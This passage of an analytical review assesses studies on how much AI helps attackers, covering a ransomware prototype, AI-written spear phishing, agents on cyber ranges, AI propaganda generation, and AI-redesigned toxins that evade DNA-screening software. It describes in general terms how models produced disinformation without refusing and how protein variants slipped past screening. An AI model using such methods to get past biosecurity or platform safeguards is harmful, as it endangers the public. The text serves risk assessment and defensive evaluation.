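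ESET (2025) said in its announcement that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and believed it to be a proof of concept or unfinished work. The NYU researchers then contacted ESET, which updated the announcement on 3 September to acknowledge that PromptLock resembled their prototype. ESET still maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

Much of the press coverage left out ESET's caution. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* reported that ESET had announced a discovery "in the wild", meaning malware circulating outside the laboratory, and iTnews reported that ESET had judged it the work of malicious actors. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, Md Raz, the paper's lead author, calls the upload "a stroke of luck" and credits the "in the wild" label with making the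 coverage so wide. He adds that none of the major antivirus products flagged the file. That is the closest the prototype came to a test against real defences, but evading a scan of an uploaded file is easier than evading security staff who are watching a live network.

Prototypes and observed use are supposed to be separate kinds of evidence, so that one can check the other. PromptLock, a university project, was counted as observed use although no attacker ever used it. A file on a malware-scanning site shows that somebody made it, but security analysts often can't tell who or why, because a criminal's early draft and a researcher's demonstration may look the same. ESET listed seven separate PromptLock files, some for Windows and some for Linux, so a database that counted samples would have gained seven entries from this one project.

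The larger danger is double counting. Someone who read the paper and the announcement separately could conclude that academics had predicted an attack and a security company had then found it, when both were describing the same program. An expert who made that mistake would probably raise their estimate of how many criminals use such tools. The bias would be worst for new kinds of attack, because there are few real cases to outweigh a false one. The authors corrected the record within days here, but an anonymous hobbyist might never have come forward.

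Careful classification can prevent some of this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news about AI harms. Its entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classes the event as a hazard, meaning a credible risk that has not yet caused harm, rather than an incident. The distinction mattered that month because Anthropic had just reported a real attack, in which a criminal used its model Claude for data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations.

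### Automated phishing

Unlike the NYU team, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) included a comparison when they tested their phishing prototype, the best-known one. Their tool, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, searches the web for information about a person, writes a profile and sends a phishing email tailored to it, a practice called spear phishing. They randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups and counted how many clicked a link in the email they received.

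| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One piece of ordinary spam, adapted by the researchers | 12% |
| Human expert | One message written to suit everyone in the group | 54% |
| AI | A separate message for each person, with no human help | 54% |
| AI with human checks | A separate message for each person, corrected where necessary | 56% |

The AI's click rate gives a U of 4.5 compared with the control message and a U of 1, or no uplift, compared with the human expert. The first ratio is relevant to a criminal who would otherwise send crude spam, and the second to one who can already write a good lure or hire someone who can. The first ratio also reflects more than the use of AI, because the AI messages were highly personalized and the control message hardly was. The human expert reached the same click rate as the AI with much less tailoring.

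The control message also differed from a typical criminal email. The researchers began with real spam from their own inboxes, but email programs blocked it, so they toned it down until it got through. The final version mentioned a research seminar, which made it somewhat relevant to people at a university. The whole group received the same message, so the 12 per cent depends heavily on how persuasive that one email was.

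The reported percentages correspond to small groups, with 3 clicks from 26 people in the control group, 13 from 24 in the expert group and 14 from 26 in the AI group. The AI messages clearly did better than the control, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of about 20 to 65 percentage points. For the AI compared with the expert, the interval is about −28 to +27 points, so the AI could have been much worse than the expert, much better, or "on par", as Heiding and colleagues describe it.

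Several features of the experiment probably raised the click rates. The volunteers came through university flyers and mailing lists, told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The tool used their answers to find the right person online, whereas a criminal would have to start with less information. However, only 60 of the 101 people clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some of the rest may never have seen the email, which would have lowered the rates. A click is only an early step in a fraud, and the study did not test whether people would then hand over passwords or money.

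The stronger case for uplift is that AI makes attacks cheaper. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write a tailored email by hand, while the AI did it for about four cents. They estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their model multiplies the click rate by the share of clicks that lead to a payment and by an assumed $136 per successful fraud. They borrowed figures for the share of clicks from legitimate marketing. With the middle figure, 2.35 per cent, and a Russian wage, the AI makes about $95 an hour and the human expert loses $2 an hour.

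However, the model counts 30 minutes of the expert's time for every email, while in the experiment the whole group received the same expert email. Dividing the 30 minutes among 25 recipients turns the expert's loss into a profit of about $81 an hour, not far below the AI's. Heiding and colleagues argue that a single message would not work on a larger and more varied audience, which is reasonable. The AI's cost advantage would then depend on how varied the targets are, and an experiment on one university population can't measure that effect.

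The models in this study are now old, and Heiding and colleagues saw rapid change even between 2023 and 2024. They would have left 25 per cent of AI-written phishing emails unaltered in the first year and 71 per cent in the second. The click rates are best read as a measure of how well models could phish one group of people in late 2024.

A later test produced a much lower rate. Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11 per cent clicked. According to the Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management (2025) republished, reporters generated several dozen emails with chatbots and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. Five of the nine drew clicks. A criminal might also pick the best drafts, so this selection makes the test a more realistic measure of what a person working with AI can do, but the result is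 weak evidence of how well an average AI email works.

This test included no emails written by people, so it has no baseline of its own. Reuters compared it with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, which found that 5.8 per cent of the simulated scam emails its clients sent to their employees succeeded. The 11 per cent in this test is about twice that, but it doesn't show that AI doubles the rate, because it is a share of people and Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) says that each person received between one and three emails. If the average was two and nobody clicked twice, about 5.6 per cent of the emails succeeded, almost the same as Proofpoint's figure. The recipients were also different, since Proofpoint's were employees at work.

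Reuters also interviewed three people forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. They had used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write convincing replies to victims' questions. Both phishing experiments tested only the opening email, so they would miss any help AI gives in the conversation that follows, where a scammer wins or loses the victim's trust.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with a more realistic baseline, real spear-phishing emails from an industry database of reported attacks. One group of participants saw three AI-written emails and another saw three real ones, with two harmless messages mixed into each set. For ethical reasons, the researchers asked participants to rate how suspicious the emails looked instead of trying to trick them into clicking, so the results are less direct evidence of how victims would behave.

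### A laboratory result in an industry report

Microsoft's main annual report on cyberthreats, the *Digital Defense Report*, later presented Heiding and colleagues' click rates as if they described real attacks. Microsoft (2025) gives 54 per cent for phishing emails automated with AI and 12 per cent for "standard attempts". These figures appear under the heading "Phishing landscape", directly after a claim that attacks had grown in scale and efficiency over the past year. The passage does not mention an experiment or volunteers. A note two sentences later cites the study, but only for a claim about profits rising fiftyfold.

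An accompanying infographic, Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), makes it harder to see where the 54 per cent figure came from. It places the figure between the share of account sign-ups that came from bots and the share of ransomware incidents that involved large-scale data theft, both of which describe real events. Its endnote attributes all data, unless otherwise stated, to Microsoft's own incident responders. In the trade press, SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* then repeated the claim in general terms, reporting that AI-generated phishing emails are 4.5 times more likely to fool recipients.

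Microsoft presented a result based on fourteen clicks by university volunteers as a fact about phishing worldwide. "Standard attempts" is also too broad a label for a single spam message that the researchers had rewritten to get past filters. Microsoft's figure can't be used to check whether the 2024 experiment predicted real attacks, because the figure comes from that experiment.

### Agents on test networks

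The NYU prototype attacked one computer at a time. To test whether AI can move through an organisation's network, researchers use cyber ranges, which are networks of machines built for practice attacks. They run an agent, a model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, and record how far it gets. One such range is the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in six of ten attempts, with the means of entry fixed beforehand.

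A result from one network may not carry over to others. *RangeFactory* (2026) therefore joins small test environments, each containing a single known flaw, into many larger networks. It produced 1,148 networks from 287 attack chains, varying the number of steps, the size of the network and how much the agent knew about its task. Agents were much better at breaking into a network than at moving between machines inside it. Varying the agent's information is useful because each hint spares it some reconnaissance that a real attacker would have to do. Even without hints, the agent has an advantage over a criminal because the researchers had confirmed that each network contained a working route.

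*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested AI systems under pressure from defences, which the NYU experiment did not. Leading systems completed a fair share of the tasks, including some that required them to move further into a network after breaking in. But they also overlooked hidden ways in, failed at long sequences of steps and gave different results when researchers repeated a run. Some set off honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to expose intruders. The study concludes that the systems were not yet reliable end-to-end attackers.

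Unreliability matters more to some attackers than to others. A criminal with thousands of possible victims can accept an agent that usually fails, as long as each attempt costs little money and failures can't be traced to him. A spy with a single target may lose the whole operation if the agent touches one decoy. A success rate averaged over many test networks is therefore a better estimate of how much the agent would help the criminal than of how much it would help the spy.

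Both studies compare agents across tasks of different difficulty, which shows where agents fail. To estimate uplift from the results, researchers would also have to test human attackers with existing hacking tools on the same networks, and record how many succeeded, how long they took and how often they set off an alarm.

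## Prototype disinformation campaigns and biological threats

Researchers who test an AI agent on a practice network can check whether it took over the machines. Propaganda succeeds only if it changes what people believe or do, and researchers can't ethically run a covert campaign on the public to measure this. Testing a biological weapon on people would also be unethical, and far more dangerous. In both fields, researchers have instead built the early part of an attack and used a computer program to predict how the rest would turn out.

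### Propaganda from small local models

An influence operation is a deceptive, organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) asked whether someone with good consumer hardware could generate the text for one. He chose models small enough to run on the operator's own machine, where no AI company can see the requests or suspend the account.

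Olejnik wrote eight personas, each with an ideology, a communication style, a tone and an instruction such as to disagree or to stay neutral. Four models each replied as every persona to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In each discussion, they answered both the original post and the comment that the original poster had picked as the most convincing. This produced 11,520 replies, none of which Olejnik posted online.

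Qwen3-30B, one of the four models, graded all the replies. It scored each reply from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance, and the three scores typically averaged between 4.1 and 4.3. Replies became more partisan when the models had an opposing argument to answer. The share of far-left and far-right replies rated extreme rose from 42–64 per cent, depending on the model, to 69–85 per cent. No model refused any request. Scores depended much more on the persona than on the model, so an operator could probably swap one model for another.

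There is no sign that Qwen favoured its own replies when grading, since they received the lowest persona scores of the four models. The larger weakness is that no person checked any of the grades. Olejnik repeated the grading with the randomness turned off and got almost the same numbers, which shows that the grader was consistent but not that it was right. Reply length could be checked without a grader. The personas asked for about 300 characters, but when the models answered the original post, only 3 to 25 per cent of replies came within a fifth of that length. Models that missed the target still earned high marks for staying in character.

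Olejnik calls the personas' consistency excessive and suggests that platforms could use it to spot AI accounts. That may work, but the study can't show it because nobody graded human commenters in the same way, and a person with fixed political views may be just as consistent. Grading the forum's own comments could have provided a human baseline.

Olejnik writes in the abstract that influence operations "can now be executed end-to-end on commodity hardware". Later in the paper, he lists five components of an automated operation: a capable model, persona instructions, a memory, rules for deciding when to act, and a way to connect to social media platforms while hiding the operator. The experiment covered only the first two. Each reply was a one-off, so the experiment didn't test whether a persona would remember what it had said the day before. Olejnik argues that the parts only need to be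 joined together, though he acknowledges that his claims about deployment are projections. He may be right about the software, but an operator would still need accounts that survive a platform's checks and an audience that reads them, and better software doesn't guarantee either.

### Text that passes as human

An earlier study used human graders. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) planned a fictional British campaign in four stages: a false news story, profiles for fake accounts, posts about the story and replies to the posts. They tested 13 models released between 2019 (GPT-2) and April 2024 (Llama 3).

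Williams and colleagues first sent each model 2,200 requests for campaign material, such as false voting dates for particular towns and invented accusations against members of parliament. Only three models refused more than a tenth of the requests in either category, and all three refused more often when the request called for a right-wing voice than for a left-wing one. A language model sorted the answers into refusals and acceptances here too, but the researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found it 96 per cent accurate on refusals and 86 per cent accurate on acceptances.

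They then asked 2,340 people in the UK to tell AI text from human text. At each stage, a participant saw 15 items from one model mixed with 15 written by people. Nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time on average. Llama 3 passed most often, at 62 per cent, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59 per cent. Both passed more often than the human writers.

The human-written text gives this study a baseline, which the propaganda-factory study lacks. On the narrow task of sounding human, the two best models matched or slightly beat people, so U was about 1 or slightly higher. But those people were members of another research team, and a professional propagandist might have written something better or just something cheaper.

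Some features of the test made the models look worse than they would in use. Participants knew that some of the text came from AI, and they saw 15 variations on one theme side by side, which makes repetition easy to notice. Other features made the models look better, since Williams and colleagues chose subjects that the models rarely refused. The models did worst on the local voting story, where they passed 44 per cent of the time, compared with 53 and 48 per cent for the left-wing and right-wing versions of a story about a politician. Foreign operations have also struggled with local detail, so in 2024 AI gave them the least help with the work where they most needed it. Newer models tended to score higher than older ones, and the best models tested are now more than two years old.

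People have one less reason to distrust a message that sounds human, but they may still not believe it or even see it. According to Williams and colleagues, the best-known Russian campaign, around the 2016 US election, had a staff of 400 at its height and published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups. Olejnik's models wrote the equivalent of more than 11 weeks of that output. But the campaign published only about two and a half items a week per employee. If the staff and output figures cover the same work, writing can't have taken up most of the staff's time, and even free machine writing would have replaced only part of their work. Researchers still disagree about how much the campaign achieved, although it reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook.

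The share of a disinformation campaign's budget spent on writing limits how much AI can save, as with the phases of a cyberattack. If AI made writing free, the same money would pay for 1.25 times as many campaigns when writing takes 20 per cent of the budget, and five times as many when it takes 80 per cent. Neither study estimated that share.

### A campaign against simulated citizens

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) added the parts that the earlier work left out, but in a simulated social network. Its 10,000 citizens, played by a language model, follow one another, read a feed and write posts. In the campaign runs, a hidden manager, also a language model, directed another 1,000 accounts that worked together to shift the citizens' opinions. The campaign had ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results.

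Each campaign run had a matching run with the same citizens and rules but no campaign. Across 13 pairs, the campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each on a scale from 0 to 10. In a separate set of 13 pairs, another campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. All three shifts were statistically significant.

The size of the shifts depends on how the simulation changes a citizen's mind. When a citizen encounters a post, a language model rates it, and a fixed formula turns the rating into a change of opinion:

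Change = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive the model finds the post, τ is the citizen's trust in its source, u is how easily the citizen changes, r shrinks when the citizen has seen the post before, λ is how fast this opinion can move, d is the direction in which the post argues, and γ is the model's confidence in its rating. As long as the other terms are not negative, a post can only move a citizen towards its own position or have no effect, so no simulated citizen can react to propaganda by hardening the opposite view. With 1,000 extra accounts arguing for one side, the simulation was almost bound to produce a shift to that side.

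The researchers also set λ themselves, and doubling it would double how far every post moves opinion. Statistical significance shows that the shifts were too regular to be accidents of a particular run, but not whether the formula resembles a human mind. In the runs about public institutions, the average citizen had about 60 rated encounters with posts, and 90 per cent of them changed the citizen's opinion, which would be true of few real people.

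Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real persuasion, and they offer the system as a way to make assumptions about campaigns explicit and test them. It can be useful for that. For example, the campaign shifted opinion on Russia and on insects by the same amount, yet citizens wrote about Russia nearly three times as often. If something similar happens on real platforms, analysts who judge a campaign by how much people talk about its subject will misjudge its effect.

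The twin runs provide a baseline with no campaign. Measuring uplift would require comparison with a campaign that had the same budget but used human writers or old-fashioned scripted bots. Even a perfect simulation of this design would measure a campaign's effect on opinion, but not how much of that effect was due to AI.

The table sets out what each of the three studies included.

| | Propaganda factories | Election test | IO Factory |
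|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of the text | A language model | 2,340 people | A language model |
| Comparison | None | Text by human writers | Same simulation without a campaign |
| Accounts | None | Written profiles only | Simulated |
| Audience | None | Participants looking for AI text | 10,000 simulated citizens |
| Platform enforcement | None | None | None described |
| Change of opinion | Not measured | Not measured | Calculated by a preset formula |

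None of the three dealt with a platform that was trying to remove the campaign. Experiments on real people can measure changes of opinion directly, but the participants have usually agreed to read the messages, and a propagandist's intended audience may not read them.

### Plans and molecules that nobody made

In the 2023 MIT class exercise, chatbots named four possible pandemic pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain such a virus, including what a person without laboratory skills might do. The exercise only gathered information. Soice and colleagues describe it as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records. Three groups of three or four people worked separately, then reported what they had learned. They could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they reported may not have come from the chatbots.

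Soice and colleagues' evidence falls well short of their conclusion that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as anyone credibly identified them. Nobody in the class attempted laboratory work, and the chatbots failed to mention a requirement that makes one of the four viruses harder to produce. The chatbots pointed to laboratory methods that were already in the scientific literature and that an expert would have picked. Unlike later trials, the exercise had no internet-only group, so it can't show how much searching the chatbots saved.

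Soice and colleagues also concede that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic. They attribute this mainly to how little the public knows about suitable pathogens, and only partly to the chatbots' limits. They judged the risk of publishing tolerable because the viruses within reach were unlikely to start a pandemic even if released. The remaining virus would certainly start one, but they considered it too difficult for non-scientists to make. By their own assessment, the plan that alarmed policymakers would probably have failed.

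A year earlier, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues had used a drug company's AI to design toxic molecules. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company, a small American firm called Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how AI drug design could be misused. The company's molecule generator normally avoids designs that it predicts to be toxic, but the team made it seek them out. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and new structures with a higher predicted toxicity. The job ran on a 2015 Mac computer, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

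The team made none of the molecules and relied on a second program to predict their toxicity. Such predictions tend to be least reliable for structures unlike any that scientists have tested. The list included known weapons, which lends the method some support, but this is not very surprising because the team had steered the generator towards compounds resembling one of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, rightly notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design tool, but not that the products were toxic.

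The experiment showed even less about uplift. Chemical weapons already exist, and a group that can't make a known one gains nothing from 40,000 more designs unless some of them are easier to make, which the team did not examine. The figure of 40,000 measures only how fast a computer can generate designs. According to Ekins, the experiment still led to briefings for the White House and other official bodies, a phone call from the FBI and coverage in more than a dozen media outlets. He also asks whether the work should have gone ahead at all.

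### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

The most thorough biological prototype tested the screening software that companies use when they make DNA to order. The software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and the companies look into close matches. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Because different chains can fold into similar shapes, AI might be able to rewrite a toxin so that the software no longer flags it but the protein still works. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

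*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether screening software would flag variants of legally controlled proteins made with freely available design software. The researchers started from 72 proteins (eWeek, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*) and generated more than 75,000 variants (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025). The screening software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Its makers then wrote patches, and the updated versions flagged 97 per cent of the variants, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026).

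The remaining 3 per cent of the tens of thousands of variants escape the software, but an attacker needs one that also works. Suppose that 10 per cent of all variants work, a figure invented for illustration. If escaping and working were unrelated, 0.3 per cent of variants would do both. But the software looks for similarity to the original protein, and a variant that differs more from the original is generally less likely to work. The variants that escape are therefore probably less likely to work than the others, which would put the true share below 0.3 per cent. The attacker also can't tell from the sequence alone which variants both escape and work.

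The 2025 study ran entirely on computers, so it could not determine how many variants worked. It used each variant's predicted shape to judge whether the protein would probably function. Several of the same researchers then tested that assumption in a laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* that variants with the right predicted shape did not necessarily keep their activity. They concluded that AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and evaded the software. They also found that checking the variants took considerable time, skill and money, which an attacker would need too.

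The laboratory work therefore lowered the estimate of danger from the computer study. Nobody has done a comparable test of the propaganda prototypes by checking their grades and simulated opinions against a real campaign. The word "reliably" in the laboratory conclusion leaves room for an occasional success, and a harmless protein may be easier or harder to redesign than a toxin. The preprint of *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* restricts the conclusion to design tools in common use in early 2024, nearly three years ago.

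*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four patched screening products could detect redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. Two worked well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better. These results are reassuring, but the test cases came only from variants that at least three of the four products had already flagged when screening the full sequence, so the study does not cover variants that most of the products had missed.

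All four products became less effective as the pieces grew less similar to the originals. Software that relies on similarity would fail if AI learned to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues judge that current design tools mostly cannot do this. Before that changes, they want developers to create screening methods that predict what a sequence does, but no such method is ready for use.

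Like the other prototypes, the screening studies do not measure uplift. Evading the software helps an attacker only if screening was the obstacle, and Soice and colleagues noted in 2023 that many DNA suppliers did not screen orders at all. Few people seem to have tried to make malicious proteins. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, a co-author of the screening studies, put the number at "close to zero", according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. His company is well placed to know about suspicious orders that its software flags, but it would know much less about disguised orders, which the 2025 study showed the software could miss.

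### How much each demonstration proves

Olejnik's models and the molecule generator both produced thousands of items on ordinary computers. An operator could have posted the models' replies as they were, but to cause harm with a molecule, somebody would have had to make it, confirm that it was toxic, produce enough of it and deliver it to victims. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) similarly argues that protein design software poses no risk until someone produces what it has designed. A large volume of output is therefore good evidence that AI can do a propagandist's writing, but poor evidence that it can give anyone a weapon.

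Uplift is not necessarily larger in propaganda than in biology. People could already write propaganda cheaply, so an AI that writes it equally well may change little if the main constraint is getting accounts and audiences. An untrained person starts with almost no ability to carry out a biological attack, so help with a difficult step could matter more, provided that the person can also manage the other steps.

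Errors also set a propagandist back much less than they do someone making a toxin. If a post gets little response, the operator sees this within hours and tries another, so a model that writes nine dull posts for every good one is still useful. A failed attempt to make a toxin wastes materials and weeks of work, and may attract the police. The unreliability that Ikonomova and colleagues found is therefore a serious obstacle, while a similar failure rate in Olejnik's experiment would hardly matter.

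Even a small increase in the chance of a successful biological attack can matter, because such an attack could kill so many people. For example, an attack might have five steps, each of which an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of completing. If AI raised the chance for the design step to 90 per cent, the attacker's overall chance of success would go from 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths per attempt would rise from 10 to 90. These figures are invented, but they show that AI can leave an attack very unlikely to succeed and still give officials good reason to worry. A single propaganda campaign rarely does harm on that scale, so evidence about one step gives much less reason for alarm until someone shows an effect on real audiences.

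A biological prototype is also more useful to defenders. An attacker who needs custom DNA has to obtain it, which creates a checkpoint, and the companies were able to patch their software before the 2025 study appeared. Propaganda has no equivalent checkpoint once the operator runs the model on their own computer. Olejnik therefore recommends that defenders focus on detecting coordinated accounts instead of restricting access to models.

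Laboratory automation may make it easier to turn a design into a physical product. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a system in Shanghai in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into DNA experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no cells or animals. Turner notes that such a system could reduce the practical skill its users need, but that the experiments did not measure how much it would help a novice.

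## Trials with biology novices and experts

In the summer of 2025, a research nonprofit called Active Site ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices to test whether AI would help them with the practical work of making a virus. It chose at random which of them could use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference between the two groups in how many people completed the main tasks. The biological prototypes ended with a plan or a design on a computer, but success in this trial depended on what people could physically make.

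### The laboratory trial

The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, including search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Active Site blocked AI tools for the control group, and only four people in that group reported using any. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions.

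Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus were the core tasks because together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. For each task, participants received a goal but no method and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

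None of the participants had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, but most were undergraduates and half were in biological fields, so they were not complete outsiders. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded, according to Active Site's summary and the paper.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measure small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Grow human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
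| Assemble DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Produce a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measure RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it. U, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not statistically significant, but AI might still have had a large effect, anywhere from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

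Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, a difference that about 150 people would have been enough to detect. The tasks turned out to be far harder, and so few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. A conventional trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

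The results for single tasks are also a poor guide to the whole sequence. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2 per cent without AI and 2.0 per cent with it, well below the rates at which people completed all three. The multiplied rates are too low because the same capable people tended to succeed repeatedly, and because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus. The multiplied rates also give a U of about 1.7, whereas the actual completions give 0.79.

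Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 per cent. These results call for some caution because the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, although other versions of the model gave similar estimates. The combined figure is also less informative about the hard tasks, because most of the successes came from the two easiest. A modest benefit is still likely, but a U of 5, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues give of an uplift worth detecting, is very unlikely because it lies above the whole interval.

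The clearest result for a single task came from growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80 against 63 per cent), but this comparison leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment. If AI affected who stayed, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

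Completion rates also don't measure how far people got. When Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher success rate at 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A second model, which counts only the furthest step each person reached, gives a probability of 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

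Faster progress matters because the trial stopped after eight weeks. Participants who ran out of time near the end might have finished with another month, in which case the trial underestimated uplift. Faster progress matters much less if the final step is the bottleneck. In the DNA task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, where it was slightly behind.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, published in 2025, made a similar comparison with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It also found no significant difference, but with only five people in each group, even four successes in one group and one in the other would not have been significant.

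### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result before anyone knew it. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table compares the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks with the actual result. The ratios are calculated from the medians.

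| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from both success rates, but the ratio between their two forecasts almost equals the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' statistical model later gave for the core tasks. They seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner more than how much AI would help, though this reading is tentative because there were only 17 virologists. It suggests a problem for risk models that rely on expert judgement, since specialists may be the least able to estimate how often people who lack their skills would succeed without AI.

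The result changed opinions only a little. In the first survey, the median forecaster put the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, at 0.3 per cent. Three months later, after learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. The median fell to 0.2 per cent, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it and 9 raising it. Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would have to show to cause more concern. If 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only about double the perceived risk, presumably because an attacker faces many obstacles outside the laboratory.

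The forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. A trial of the same size could not test that forecast, because reliably telling 7 per cent from 5 per cent would take about 2,200 people in each group.

### A much larger effect on a computer

In the same month as Active Site's result, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a far larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Researchers at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with several AI models and some with only the internet. The novices had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. They were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

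That figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), not of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so U was about 3.4. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, while experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

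The trial's result is less certain than its narrow interval implies. Only ten people, all from subjects such as English and philosophy, did six of the eight sets of problems, and they alternated between working with and without AI rather than being assigned at random. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and usually did one programming or design task each. However many questions the ten answered, another ten people might use AI better or worse.

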